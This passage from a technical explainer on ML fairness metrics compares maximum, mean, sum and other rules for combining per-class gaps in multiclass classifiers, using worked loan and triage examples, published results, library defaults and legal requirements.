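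Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between the two groups' outcomes. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) defines approximate demographic parity by limiting this distance. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) applies a similar statistical distance to individuals instead of groups. Someone first rates how different any two people are, from 0 to 1, and the distance between their outcome probabilities may not exceed that rating.

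Half the sum equals the largest gap that merging outcomes can produce, so an auditor who reports it doesn't have to guess which outcomes to merge. For model Q, the largest gap is 0.30, which comes from merging refusals with small loans. For model P, the same merging gives a gap of zero, but half the sum is 0.20 because a different merging gives that gap.

Half the sum ignores how far each person would have to move. If the four loan outcomes count as steps on a ladder, matching the rates under P takes 20 steps per 100 applicants in group A, from refusal to a small loan. Under Q it takes 60, because 30 people have to move up two steps each. Q is 1.5 times as unfair as P by half the sum, but three times as unfair by the number of steps. The second measure is an *earth mover's distance*, which multiplies the share of people who move by the distance they move. Unlike the three rules, it requires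 a judgement about how far apart the outcomes are.

### When the rules must agree under demographic parity

The mean is the sum divided by the number of classes, K. When K is fixed, the two rules rank models in the same order, and a tolerance of 0.05 on the mean is the same constraint as a tolerance of 0.05K on the sum. The rankings can differ only when the models have different numbers of classes.

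Under demographic parity, the signed differences between two groups add up to zero, which is why both gaps are the same size when there are two classes. With three classes, there is still very little freedom. Unless some differences are zero, two of them have one sign and the third has the other, so the third is as large as the first two together. The largest gap therefore equals the sum of the other two, which is half the total:

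maximum = ½ × sum, for K = 2 or K = 3.

With two groups, the mean is then equal to the maximum for two classes and to two thirds of the maximum for three. In both cases, all three rules rank any set of models in the same order, so a developer comparing models can use any of them.

Grazioso and colleagues published one-vs-rest gaps for three-class models, which can be used as a check. Their second dataset records whether students dropped out, were still enrolled or graduated. Each figure in the table is an average over ten splits of the data.

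| Dataset and groups | Average gap in each class | Half the sum | Published maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 0.0487, 0.3228, 0.2741 | 0.3228 | 0.3228 |
| Adult, by race | 0.1024, 0.0431, 0.1455 | 0.1455 | 0.1455 |
| Students, by gender | 0.1945, 0.0400, 0.2345 | 0.2345 | 0.2345 |
| Students, international or not | 0.1366, 0.0739, 0.1332 | 0.1719 | 0.1719 |

In the last row, the largest of the three average gaps is 0.1366, well below the published maximum of 0.1719, but half the sum of the gaps matches the published figure. The class with the largest gap evidently changed from split to split, probably because only about 2.5% of the students were international and their rates were unstable. With two groups and three classes, the maximum equals half the sum in every split, so the same is true of their averages. An auditor who has only the averaged gaps can therefore recover the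 average maximum by adding the gaps and halving the total.

The root-mean-square can rank two models differently even when the maximum, the mean and the sum agree. Suppose one three-class model has gaps of 0.20, 0.20 and 0, and another has gaps of 0.21, 0.105 and 0.105. The second is less fair under the maximum, the mean and the sum, but its root-mean-square is lower, at 0.148 against 0.163. For each model, the root-mean-square lies between the mean and the maximum, but this doesn't guarantee that it ranks the models in the same order as they do.

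From four classes on, the maximum no longer determines the sum. It does still limit it. Let M be the largest gap and H half the sum. Then

M ≤ H ≤ ⌊K/2⌋ × M,

where ⌊K/2⌋ is K/2 rounded down. To see why, separate the classes in which group A has a surplus from those in which it has a shortfall. The gaps on each side add up to H. The largest gap is on one of the two sides, so H is at least M. One of the sides contains at most ⌊K/2⌋ classes, and none of its gaps exceeds M, so H is at most ⌊K/2⌋ × M.

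The two loan models are at opposite ends of this range. P has one surplus and one shortfall, each 0.20, so H equals M. Q has two surpluses and two shortfalls, each 0.15, so H is twice M.

An auditor can also use the inequality to determine when the choice of rule can't matter. A reversal requires one model to have the larger M and the smaller H, which is possible only if its M is less than ⌊K/2⌋ times the other model's. With four or five classes, the rules must therefore agree, apart from a possible tie, whenever one model's largest gap is at least twice the other's. With ten classes, the largest gap must be at least five times the other's to guarantee agreement.

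A tolerance on one rule turns into a looser guarantee on the other as K grows:

| Number of classes | Highest possible half-sum if no gap exceeds 0.05 | Highest possible gap if the mean doesn't exceed 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With ten classes, a model can keep the maximum gap within 0.05 even though a quarter of one group would need different outcomes to match the other group. A model can also keep the mean gap within 0.05 while having a gap of 0.25 in one class, if another class has the opposite gap and the remaining eight have none.

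With many classes, a limit on the maximum gap can become almost meaningless. Suppose a recruitment system assigned people to 28 jobs, the number of professions in the biographies Han and colleagues use. It could assign group A to each of the first 14 jobs at a rate of 0.05 and group B to none of them, then assign B to each of the other 14 at a rate 0.05 higher than A's. No gap would exceed 0.05, but 70% of group A would be in jobs that nobody from group B got.

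A sharper test than the inequality for two particular models is to sort each model's gaps from largest to smallest and compare the running totals. If one model's total is at least as high as the other's at every step, that model can't be fairer under the maximum, the mean, the sum or any generalized mean with p of 1 or more. This follows from a standard result about majorization, the comparison of sorted lists by their running totals. The totals are 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40 for P, and 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 for Q. P's total is higher for the first two steps and Q's is higher from the third, so the ranking can depend on the rule.

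### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Recall gaps don't have to offset each other, so the zero-sum condition disappears and the rules can disagree even with two classes. Suppose one model has recall gaps of 0.20 and 0, and another has 0.15 and 0.15:

| Rule | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In general, the sum is only guaranteed to be at least the maximum and at most K times the maximum. For four classes, a reversal is possible whenever the larger of the two maxima is less than four times the smaller, whereas under demographic parity the larger had to be less than twice the smaller.

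With recall gaps, the sum also no longer measures how many people are affected. A recall gap of 0.20 for premium loans concerns 20 of every 100 applicants who merit one. If only 5% of the group merit a premium loan, the gap concerns one in every 100 group members. A recall gap of 0.20 for refusals might concern ten times as many people, but it adds the same amount to the sum. Han and colleagues compare the mean rule to "macro" averaging in ordinary accuracy scores, which gives each class the same influence however few cases it contains. An auditor who wants to count people has to weight each recall gap by the class's share of the group.

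Equalized odds mixes the two cases. Within a group, the decision rates for each true class add up to 1, so the signed differences cancel within each row of the normalized confusion matrix, but not between rows. The three-outcome lender from the discussion of merged error rates had six gaps of 0.10 and three of zero, so the maximum is 0.10 and the sum is 0.60. Dividing that sum by the three classes gives a mean of 0.20, while dividing it by the nine cells gives 0.067. A tolerance on "the mean equalized-odds gap" is therefore ambiguous without a stated denominator.

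A tidier method is to first take half the sum of the absolute gaps within each true class. This gives the share of one group's applicants in that class who would need different decisions, which is 0.10 for all three classes in this example. The auditor can then take the maximum, mean or sum of the K results, one for each true class. With two or three classes, the largest result is also the largest gap in the whole matrix, by the same zero-sum argument as before.

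Without the zero-sum condition, reversals may be common in practice. Monnier and colleagues found many when they combined gaps between groups, which don't offset each other either. They trained seven standard classifiers on the two-class Adult data and measured recall for high earners in ten groups defined by sex and race. They ranked the classifiers by several rules, including the sum of the gaps, the maximum and the share of gaps above 0.2 or 0.3. Some rules compared the groups in pairs and others compared each group with the average. Each classifier was the fairest under at least one rule. A support vector classifier was the fairest by the largest pairwise gap and the least fair by both threshold rules.

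In this experiment, reversals happened among ordinary models trained on the same data, so they aren't limited to examples built to produce them. The experiment isn't a direct test of the three class rules, because it had one class and ten groups, and part of the disagreement came from rules other than the maximum, the mean and the sum.

Monnier and colleagues also constructed sets of rates to show what a maximum can miss. In four of their examples, the lowest group rate is 0.1 and the highest is 0.9, so the largest pairwise gap is always 0.8. In one example, three groups have the same rate and the fourth is far away, while in another the groups are spread out. If the rates in the second example are evenly spaced, the six pairwise gaps add up to about 2.67, compared with 2.40 for the single outlier. Squaring the gaps before adding them reverses the order, because the outlier produces three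 gaps of 0.8 and the even spacing produces only one.

They then drew 1,000 random sets of rates and compared how different rules ranked them, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations between rules ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 for eight, so the ranking depended more on the rule when the list of gaps was longer. Real models don't produce uniformly random rates, so the direction of this effect matters more than the exact figures. The same probably holds for a longer list of classes.

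### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, the order of the two steps can change the score. In this example, there are three groups and three outcomes:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Group C | Largest pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Standard loan | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Premium loan | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An auditor who follows Han and colleagues combines the groups first, finds a gap of 0.2 for each outcome, and gets a sum of 0.6. If the auditor instead adds up the gaps over the outcomes for each pair of groups, the sum is 0.4 for all three pairs (A and B, A and C, and B and C), so the largest sum is 0.4.

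Half of 0.4 is 0.2, the share of any one group that would need different outcomes to match any other group. Halving the first auditor's 0.6 gives 0.3, which is not the distance between any two groups, because that auditor added the refusal gap for group A, the standard-loan gap for group B and the premium-loan gap for group C as if they belonged to one comparison.

Under the maximum rule, it doesn't matter whether the auditor combines the gaps across classes or across pairs of groups first, because either order gives the largest gap in the table. The order also doesn't matter if the auditor averages over both classes and pairs. It can matter when a rule mixes maximums and sums. Adding up the largest gap in each class always gives at least as much as summing each pair's gaps across classes and taking the largest sum.

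The order alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second lender's rates for the three outcomes are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for group A, and 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20 for both group B and group C.

| Score | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Largest gap in each class, then the sum | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Sum for each pair of groups, then the largest | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With only three classes, the maximum and the sum rank the lenders the same way for any one pair of groups. The second lender is less fair when measured by the largest gap or the largest pairwise sum, and fairer only when the auditor adds up the largest gap in each class.

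When Grazioso and colleagues divided people in the Adult data by both sex and race, which makes four groups, the average gaps for the three classes were 0.1738, 0.3390 and 0.3313. Half their sum is 0.422, but the published maximum is only 0.3462. With three classes, half the sum of the gaps between any two groups cannot exceed the largest of those gaps, so the extra 0.076 arises because the largest gaps in different classes came from different pairs of groups. If the sum is meant to count people, the auditor should therefore add the gaps over classes within each pair first, and then take the largest or the average of these sums over pairs.

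Whichever rule the auditor chooses, it is important to compare the groups within each class before combining the results across classes. Han and colleagues mention summarizing all the classes within each group first and then comparing the summaries, but they set this aside because it mainly measures how well a model copes with rare classes. Under demographic parity, comparing the groups' averages would never show a gap, because each group's rates add up to 1 and so average 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

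Some published metrics combine the classes before comparing the groups. Grazioso and colleagues criticize one by Purificato and colleagues that adds up a group's precision for each class (the share of people assigned to the class who belong there) and compares the totals. If the precisions for two classes are 0.9 and 0.5 in one group and 0.5 and 0.9 in the other, both totals are 1.4 and the difference is zero, although each class has a gap of 0.4.

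Sheng and colleagues do something similar in their version of equalized odds. For each class, they average a group's recall and false-positive rate, then compare the groups by that average. Suppose recall is 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and the false-positive rates are 0.20 and 0.30. The classifier does worse for group B on both measures, but both averages are 0.50, so the computed gap for this class is zero and no rule for combining classes can recover the difference.

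### Adding and splitting classes

The rules also respond differently when the list of outcomes changes. Suppose the lender adds new loan products to the system but hasn't given them to anyone. Every applicant under model P gets the same decision as before, and each new class has a gap of zero.

| Rule for model P | Original 4 classes | 5 classes | 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
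| Sum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Root-mean-square | 0.141 | 0.126 | 0.100 |

The lender can halve the mean and meet a tolerance of 0.05 by adding four unused outcomes, without changing how it treats anyone. In general, adding m classes with no gaps to the original K multiplies the mean by K/(K + m). An auditor can prevent this by fixing the list of classes in advance or by leaving out classes that nobody receives. Leaving out unused classes is only a partial remedy, because a class that a few people receive at equal rates across groups lowers the mean almost as much.

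The sum has the opposite weakness. One of the tests that Sheng and colleagues apply to measures of inequality between groups is to duplicate every entry in the list. Duplicating a list of class gaps doubles the sum but leaves the maximum and the mean unchanged. For example, a classifier with eight classes and a recall gap of 0.15 in each has a sum of 1.20, twice that of a classifier with four such classes. The sum of recall gaps is therefore a poor basis for comparing tasks with different numbers of classes.

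Another test moves a small amount from a larger gap to a smaller one. If the gaps 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.18 and 0.12, the sum and the mean stay the same. The maximum falls if 0.20 was larger than every other gap, and otherwise it doesn't change.

Splitting a class under demographic parity differs from duplicating it because the people in the original class are divided between the new ones. Suppose the lender divides refusals into "insufficient income" and "incomplete file", and small loans into two repayment lengths. If each of P's gaps of 0.20 splits evenly, the system has six classes, four of them with gaps of 0.10. The maximum falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.10 to 0.067, although the lender refuses the same people. The sum remains 0.40.

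Splitting a class in two can never lower the sum, because the gaps in the two parts add up to at least the gap in the original class. It raises the sum when differences between the groups cancel out within the original class. Under P, both groups receive standard loans at a rate of 0.25. If those loans come at two interest rates, group A might receive high-interest loans at a rate of 0.20 and low-interest ones at 0.05, and group B the reverse. Splitting standard loans this way raises the sum from 0.40 to 0.70 and the mean from 0.10 to 0.14. The maximum stays at 0.20, the gap in refusals, because the two new gaps are each 0.15.

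## Deciding which rule fits the purpose

Model P has the larger single gaps, while model Q has gaps in every class. Which is worse depends on whom each model harms and how badly, so the lender can't choose between them from the scores alone, even if it calculates every score correctly.

### The case for the maximum

A limit on the maximum applies to every class. If the limit is 0.05, the refusal gap can't exceed 0.05, however well the classifier does on the other outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues use the maximum for all their metrics and justify it by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society's arrangements by how they treat its least advantaged members.

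The maximum works well, for example, for a hospital triage system that sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases. If the system correctly labels 90% of the emergencies in one group but only 60% in another, and the other two classes have no gap, the maximum is 0.30 and the mean is 0.10. Few hospitals would accept that equal treatment of routine patients makes up for missed emergencies, so the mean would understate the problem.

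The appeal to Rawls is a weaker argument than the example. Rawls cared about how well off the worst-off people are, whereas a gap measures the distance between two groups. Model P refuses 45% of group A and 25% of group B. The lender could remove every gap by moving 20 of every 100 group B applicants from a small loan to refusal, and nobody in group A would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. All three rules would score it as an improvement, so the objection applies to the mean and the sum as well as the maximum. A lender who takes Rawls seriously should also check that the worst-off group's own refusal rate falls.

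The maximum also does not reflect progress on any gap except the largest. Suppose the lender improves model Q so that group A receives standard and premium loans at the same rates as group B, while 40% of group A applicants are refused and 10% receive small loans. Two gaps of 0.15 remain instead of four, and the number of group A applicants who would need a different outcome falls from 30 to 15 per 100, but the maximum is still 0.15. Grazioso and colleagues list their reliance on the maximum as a limitation of their work.

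### The mean, the sum and the root-mean-square

The mean describes the fairness gap for a typical class. It suits tasks in which no outcome matters much more than another, such as sending customer enquiries to the right department. It also allows comparisons between tasks with different numbers of classes.

The mean's weakness is that classes with little or no gap dilute a serious one. If the hospital divides routine care into eight kinds of appointment, none with a gap, the triage system has ten classes and its mean gap falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The system still misses emergencies in one group four times as often as in the other. Anyone who reports a mean should therefore publish the largest gap next to it.

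Under the sum rule, disparity accumulates across classes. For demographic parity with two groups, the sum has the clearest meaning of the three rules, because half of it is the share of one group whose outcomes would have to change to match the other group's. It therefore suits a lender who wants to know how many people a model affects.

The sum of recall gaps has no such meaning, and it grows with the number of classes. Gaps of 0.03 in each of ten classes add up to 0.30, the same as the triage system's single gap in emergencies, which most people would find far worse. Small gaps from sampling noise also add up. A tolerance on the sum therefore makes sense only for a fixed list of classes.

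The root-mean-square is a compromise that gives large gaps more weight but still counts small ones. Cutting a gap from 0.20 to 0.19 lowers the sum of the squares by 0.0039, while cutting one from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers it by 0.0009, so a developer who minimizes the root-mean-square will usually work on the large gaps first. The result is neither a number of people nor the size of any actual gap, so few readers could say what a score of 0.14 means. Harmless classes also dilute it, though less than they dilute the mean. It is probably more useful for comparing models during development than for setting a published limit.

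### Weights for severity and frequency

None of these rules accounts for which outcomes are worse. Suppose a third model treats group B as before but refuses only 5% of group A and gives 45% of them a small loan, the reverse of model P. Its gaps are again 0.20, 0.20, 0 and 0, so it gets the same score as P under every rule, even though it refuses a far smaller share of group A than of group B.

One remedy is to multiply each gap by a weight for its severity. If the refusal gap counts v times as much as any other gap, the weighted sums are

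- model P: 0.20v + 0.20;
- model Q: 0.15v + 0.45.

They are equal at v = 5. To choose between the models, the lender only has to decide whether a gap in refusals is more or less than five times as serious as a gap in another outcome. Q is less fair if v is below 5, and P is less fair if v is above 5. Under a weighted maximum, P is less fair for every v of 1 or more.

However, severity weights still don't show the direction of a gap, so the third model gets the same score as P for any value of v.

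Weights can also reflect how common each class is. For recall gaps, such weights make the sum account for how many people are affected, but gaps in rare classes then add very little to it. If emergencies make up 2% of the hospital's patients, the recall gap of 0.30 contributes only 0.006, less than the 0.009 from a gap of 0.01 among routine patients, who make up 90%. Under demographic parity, frequency weights are a mistake, because the rates are already shares of the whole group. A gap of 0.02 in premium loans is small partly because few people get one, and multiplying it by the frequency of premium loans would count their rarity twice.

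Monnier and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for demographic groups. Giving more weight to large groups reduces the influence of unreliable estimates, while giving more weight to small groups draws attention to people an audit might otherwise overlook. Both choices are defensible, so an auditor who uses weights should publish them along with the unweighted gaps.

### The share of people treated differently

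Sabato and colleagues build frequency weights into their measure for equalized odds. For each true class, they assume a common baseline, which is a set of rates for the possible decisions. In each group, some people get a decision drawn from the baseline, and the rest get one drawn from some other distribution. It follows from their definition that the smallest possible share of people in the second category is

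η = 1 − min (group's rate ÷ baseline rate),

where the minimum runs over all decisions with a positive baseline rate. The measure multiplies each η by the number of people it applies to, as a share of the population, and adds up the results. It uses whichever baseline makes the total smallest.

For example, suppose that 1% of the people in each of two equal groups have a disease, and a classifier misses 20% of the patients in group A and 40% in group B. The best baseline is group A's rates, 0.80 for a correct diagnosis and 0.20 for a miss. No one in group A then departs from the baseline, but 25% of the patients in group B do (1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25). They make up 12.5% of all patients but only 0.125% of the population.

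The classifier misses twice as many patients in group B as in group A, but the result is close to zero. For rare classes, it would be better to report the share within each true class, here 12.5%, before weighting it by frequency.

The measure has two advantages. It has the same unit as the classifier's error rate, a share of the population, so an auditor can compare the two directly. The auditor can also treat some decisions as equivalent, such as predicting a vote for either of two similar parties, and Sabato and colleagues prove that this never raises the score. The sum has the same property under demographic parity, but the maximum and the mean can rise. For example, merging model Q's four outcomes into two pairs can double both.

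### When the outcomes have an order

Loan tiers, triage levels and grades are ordered from worse to better, and a fairness score can use that order. *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that rates job applicants as bad, okay, good or excellent. An applicant who deserves "okay" would feel unfairly treated if rated "bad", but probably not if rated "good".

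They propose comparing people in pairs. *Pairwise demographic parity* means that if one draws a person at random from each of two groups, each is equally likely to receive the better outcome:

Pr(a's outcome is better) = Pr(b's outcome is better).

The score is the absolute difference between the share of pairs in which one group's applicant does better and the share in which the other group's applicant does. With more than two groups, it is the largest such difference. Under model P, the group A applicant does better in 32.5% of pairs and the group B applicant in 42.5%, with ties in the rest, so the score is 0.10. Under model Q, the shares are 22.5% and 52.5%, so the score is 0.30.

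*Pairwise equal opportunity* makes the same comparison only among pairs in which one person merits the better outcome. An applicant from group A who is better than a rival from group B must be as likely to get the better rating as an applicant from group B who is better than a rival from group A. A perfect classifier always satisfies this, but may fail pairwise demographic parity. Kleindessner and colleagues think it suits an online car market that rates cars from one to ten. Sellers care much more about losing comparisons they should win than about whether cars of true quality three have the same chance of being rated seven whoever sells them.

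Pairwise demographic parity is a looser condition than ordinary demographic parity, and two groups can satisfy it even when their outcomes are very different. Suppose half of group A gets a small loan and half a standard loan, while half of group B is refused and half gets a premium loan. Each group has the better outcome in half of the comparisons, so the score is zero, although no one in group A gets the same outcome as anyone in group B.

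Cumulative rates avoid this problem. Sheng and colleagues use them to measure fairness when a model predicts a number, but they work equally well for ordered classes. Instead of asking how many people get exactly a small loan, the auditor asks how many get a small loan or worse:

| Outcome | Group B | Group A, model P | Gap under P | Group A, model Q | Gap under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
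| Small loan or worse | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Standard loan or worse | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The largest cumulative gap is 0.20 for P and 0.30 for Q, so Q is now less fair even under the maximum rule. The cumulative gaps add up to 0.20 for P and 0.60 for Q. These totals are the earth mover's distances from the previous section, measured in steps per applicant.

The total gives every step on the ladder equal weight, but the lender can test how much this matters. If the step from refusal to a small loan counts w times as much as each of the others, the totals are 0.20w for P and 0.15w + 0.45 for Q, which are equal at w = 9. Q is therefore less fair than P unless the first step counts at least nine times as much as each of the others.

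The auditor should keep the signs of the cumulative gaps. Under both P and Q, group A's share of bad outcomes is at least as high as group B's at every cut-off. Under the third model, the first gap changes sign and favours group A. For a lender whose outcomes have an agreed order, signed cumulative gaps are a better basis for a decision than the maximum, mean or sum of the ordinary gaps.

### Evidence from combining groups

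The most detailed study of how to choose a rule is by Monnier and colleagues. It concerns demographic groups and a yes-or-no outcome, so each group has a single rate, such as its recall, and the task is to reduce a list of group rates to one score. They divide this into three steps:

1. Compare the groups, either in pairs or with the average, by subtracting or dividing.
2. Optionally, weight the results by group size, by the importance of an attribute, or by the number of attributes in which two groups differ.
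3. Combine the results with a norm such as the sum or the maximum, with an ordered weighted average, or by counting the share of gaps above a threshold.

They also include *mutual information*, which skips the comparison step. It measures how strongly the outcome depends on group membership, is zero when the two are unrelated, and works for any number of outcomes. If the lender's two groups are the same size, it is about 0.073 bits for both P and Q, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

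The choice of steps matters because very different patterns can have the same largest gap, as in the earlier examples of one outlying group and an even spread. The table adds another pattern from Monnier and colleagues, in which the groups form two blocks, and compares all three under more measures. The exact rates are illustrative.

| Measure | One group apart (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Two blocks (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | Even spread (0.9, 0.63, 0.37, 0.1) |
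|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise gap | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sum of pairwise gaps | 2.40 | 3.20 | 2.67 |
| Largest distance from the average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sum of distances from the average | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Share of pairwise gaps above 0.1 | 50% | 67% | 100% |

The pattern with one group apart scores worst on the largest distance from the average, the pattern with two blocks scores worst on the sums, and the even spread has the most gaps above 0.1. Monnier and colleagues don't consider any of these patterns worse in general. They advise users to decide which would be most harmful in their setting and pick a measure that penalizes it.

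Their ranking of seven classifiers on the Adult data shows that the choice of measure can determine which model ranks first. The decision tree, for example, did poorly under the norms but had the smallest share of gaps above 0.2. In their random samples, the measures agreed less for eight groups than for four, and agreement mostly kept falling as the number of groups rose to 20.

Switching from the sum of distances from the average to the sum of pairwise gaps moved a set of rates by at most 285 places in a ranking of 1,000. Switching from the sum of distances from the average to the maximum distance moved a set by up to 853 places. In these samples, the choice between a sum and a maximum could therefore matter much more than the choice of what to compare each group with.

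Part of this carries over to classes. The third step works on any list of gaps, so a maximum over classes hides the same differences in pattern as a maximum over groups. The first step does not carry over, because there is no reason the refusal rate should equal the premium-loan rate. Some patterns are also impossible under demographic parity, such as a gap in one class and none in the others.

Monnier and colleagues also apply their advice to two well-known datasets. For the Adult data, where they worry about broad and persistent inequality, they suggest the sum of pairwise gaps. For COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, they want to avoid a much higher risk of unjust imprisonment for any one group, and they suggest the share of pairwise gaps above a high threshold. A maximum would fit that concern better. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so a single pair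 with an extreme gap gives a score of only about 0.02, and the score stays the same however large that gap becomes.

Sheng and colleagues use simulated data to argue against the maximum. When they kept the largest difference between groups fixed and added more groups in between, the maximum stayed the same, but their own measure, which uses every group's rate, fell. They also found that some methods for correcting bias balanced most groups but failed for a few, which affected the maximum greatly and their measure very little. They consider their measure's stability an advantage, but an auditor who wants to find those few groups has a reason to keep the maximum.

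Their measure belongs to the same family as the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Such an index is useful for comparing group rates within one class, but it shouldn't replace the maximum, mean or sum rule for combining gaps across classes. It is zero whenever all its inputs are equal, so applying it to model Q's four gaps of 0.15 would make Q look perfectly fair.

### What software calculates by default

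Many fairness libraries don't require a choice between class rules because they handle only one favourable outcome. Fairlearn's equalized-odds function, for example, returns the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics*, the guide to its Guardian AI library, describes a default that subtracts the rate of the other subgroups from each subgroup's rate and returns the mean. The source code of fairdo, another Python library, defaults to the maximum, although the description in the code gives the sum as the default.

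Defaults can also change between versions. An older version of *Fairness*, the reference page for Oracle's AutoMLx library, lists ratios and the maximum as defaults, while a later version lists differences and the mean. A user who upgrades without setting these options could get a different score for the same model.

Holistic AI's library handles several classes, but its "mean" and "max" options combine groups rather than classes. According to Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.multiclass_statistical_parity*, the function calculates a distance between each pair of groups over all classes, then takes the mean of these distances by default. Holistic AI's *Measuring Bias in multiclass classification*, a tutorial with three classes and two groups, prints 0.052 for both options because there is only one pair of groups. Its text wrongly says that the maximum is higher.

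The documentation also leaves unclear how the function combines the classes. It calls the distance a "mean absolute deviation", but in its worked example, the two groups that differ most have gaps of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The mean of these is 0.33, while the function returns 0.5. That could be either half the sum of the gaps or the largest gap, because the two are always equal for three classes. Running the function on the four-class model Q would show which one it calculates, since half the sum is 0.30 for that model and the largest gap is 0.15.

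Holistic AI's *Multi-Class Classification* considers values below 0.1 fair for both the maximum and the mean, although the maximum can never be lower than the mean. Suppose four of five groups have identical rates and the fifth is at a distance of 0.20 from each of them. Four of the ten pairwise distances are then 0.20 and the rest are zero, so the mean is 0.08, which passes, and the maximum is 0.20, which fails.

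The same page applies the limit of 0.1 to four metrics. In the tutorial, the model passes on demographic parity (0.052) and average odds (0.076). It fails on the difference in true-positive rates (0.172) and on a version of equal opportunity that uses the whole confusion matrix (0.322).

A tolerance of 0.1 is common for binary decisions. TrustyAI's *Bias metrics* calls a model reasonably fair if the gap between two groups is smaller than this, on the grounds that other factors, such as sample size, could explain the difference. That reasoning doesn't transfer to the mean, maximum or sum of many gaps, each of which responds differently to noise. Fairlearn warns against a similar mistake with the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal employment law and, it says, has no validity elsewhere. A lender should set its own tolerance for the rule it uses and explain what a score at that limit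 means for applicants.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures. Following an amendment in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify a metric or which outcomes to measure bias on. A lender with four outcomes might therefore formally meet the requirement by testing only approval against refusal. For model Q, that test would show a gap of 0.15 but would not reveal that 50% of group B get a standard or premium loan, against 20% of group A.

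European non-discrimination law prohibits apparently neutral practices that put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is objectively justified. Statistics can create a presumption of discrimination, and the lender must then prove that it did not discriminate. Courts decide whether a disadvantage is serious enough, and no fairness score can settle that question. A low mean would probably be a weak defence if the claimant could point to one important outcome with a large gap. Grazioso and colleagues recommend that developers document why they chose a fairness metric, and it makes sense to document the choice of rule for combining classes too.

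New York City's Local Law 144 has more specific requirements for automated hiring tools. The city's rules, adopted in 2023, cover tools that sort candidates into several categories, such as leadership styles. For each category, the auditor must calculate the rate at which each demographic group receives it and divide that rate by the highest group's rate. Employers must publish these ratios, but the rules set no pass mark and don't require a combined score, so no one has to choose between a maximum, a mean and a sum. In a category such as "reject", however, the group with the highest rate is the worst off, so a low ratio means that a group does better than the comparison group.

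## Estimating the score when some classes are rare

An auditor observes a classifier's rates in a sample of people, not its true rates. Even if the classifier treats two groups identically, their sample rates will differ slightly by chance. Each gap is an absolute value, so these chance differences can't cancel out, and they make a fair classifier look unfair.

### The noise in one gap

Suppose the true rates for one class are p(a) and p(b), and the auditor estimates them from n(a) and n(b) people. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical distance from the true value over repeated samples, is

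SE = √( p(a)(1 − p(a))/n(a) + p(b)(1 − p(b))/n(b) ).

If recall is 0.80 in both groups and the sample contains 356 class members from each group, the standard error of the estimated recall gap is 0.03.

The signed difference is correct on average, but its absolute value is too high on average. If the true difference is zero and the errors follow a normal distribution, the average measured gap is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. Here that average is 0.024. The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap grows. The average measured gap is 0.035 when the true gap is 0.03, and 0.0605 when the true gap is 0.06.

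Rare classes make recall much harder to estimate than the rates used for demographic parity. Recall is calculated only over the people who merit the class, so if only 20 people in a group of 1,000 merit a premium loan, a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.09. The rates for demographic parity are calculated over the whole group, so they are mainly unreliable when the group is small. If 2% of the same 1,000 people receive premium loans, the standard error of that rate is only 0.004, less than the 0.014 for a refusal rate of 30%.

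### What noise adds under each rule

Take a classifier with no true recall gaps and a standard error of 0.03 for every class. The recall gaps for different classes come from different people, so their errors are independent. The average scores are then:

| Number of classes | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.24 |
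| 40 | 0.024 | 0.073 | 0.96 |

With ten classes, the maximum gap for this perfectly fair classifier exceeds a limit of 0.05 in 63% of samples, while the mean gap almost never does. The sum has the largest bias, but only because it is ten times the mean.

In the table, the sample grows with the number of classes. If the auditor divides the same people among 20 equally common classes rather than 10, each class has half as many people and the standard error rises to 0.042. The average mean then rises from 0.024 to 0.034, and the average sum from 0.24 to 0.68.

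In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same effect in scores that combine demographic groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly among 5 to 150 groups and tested six scores, including the highest rate minus the lowest. All six were too high on average, and the bias grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

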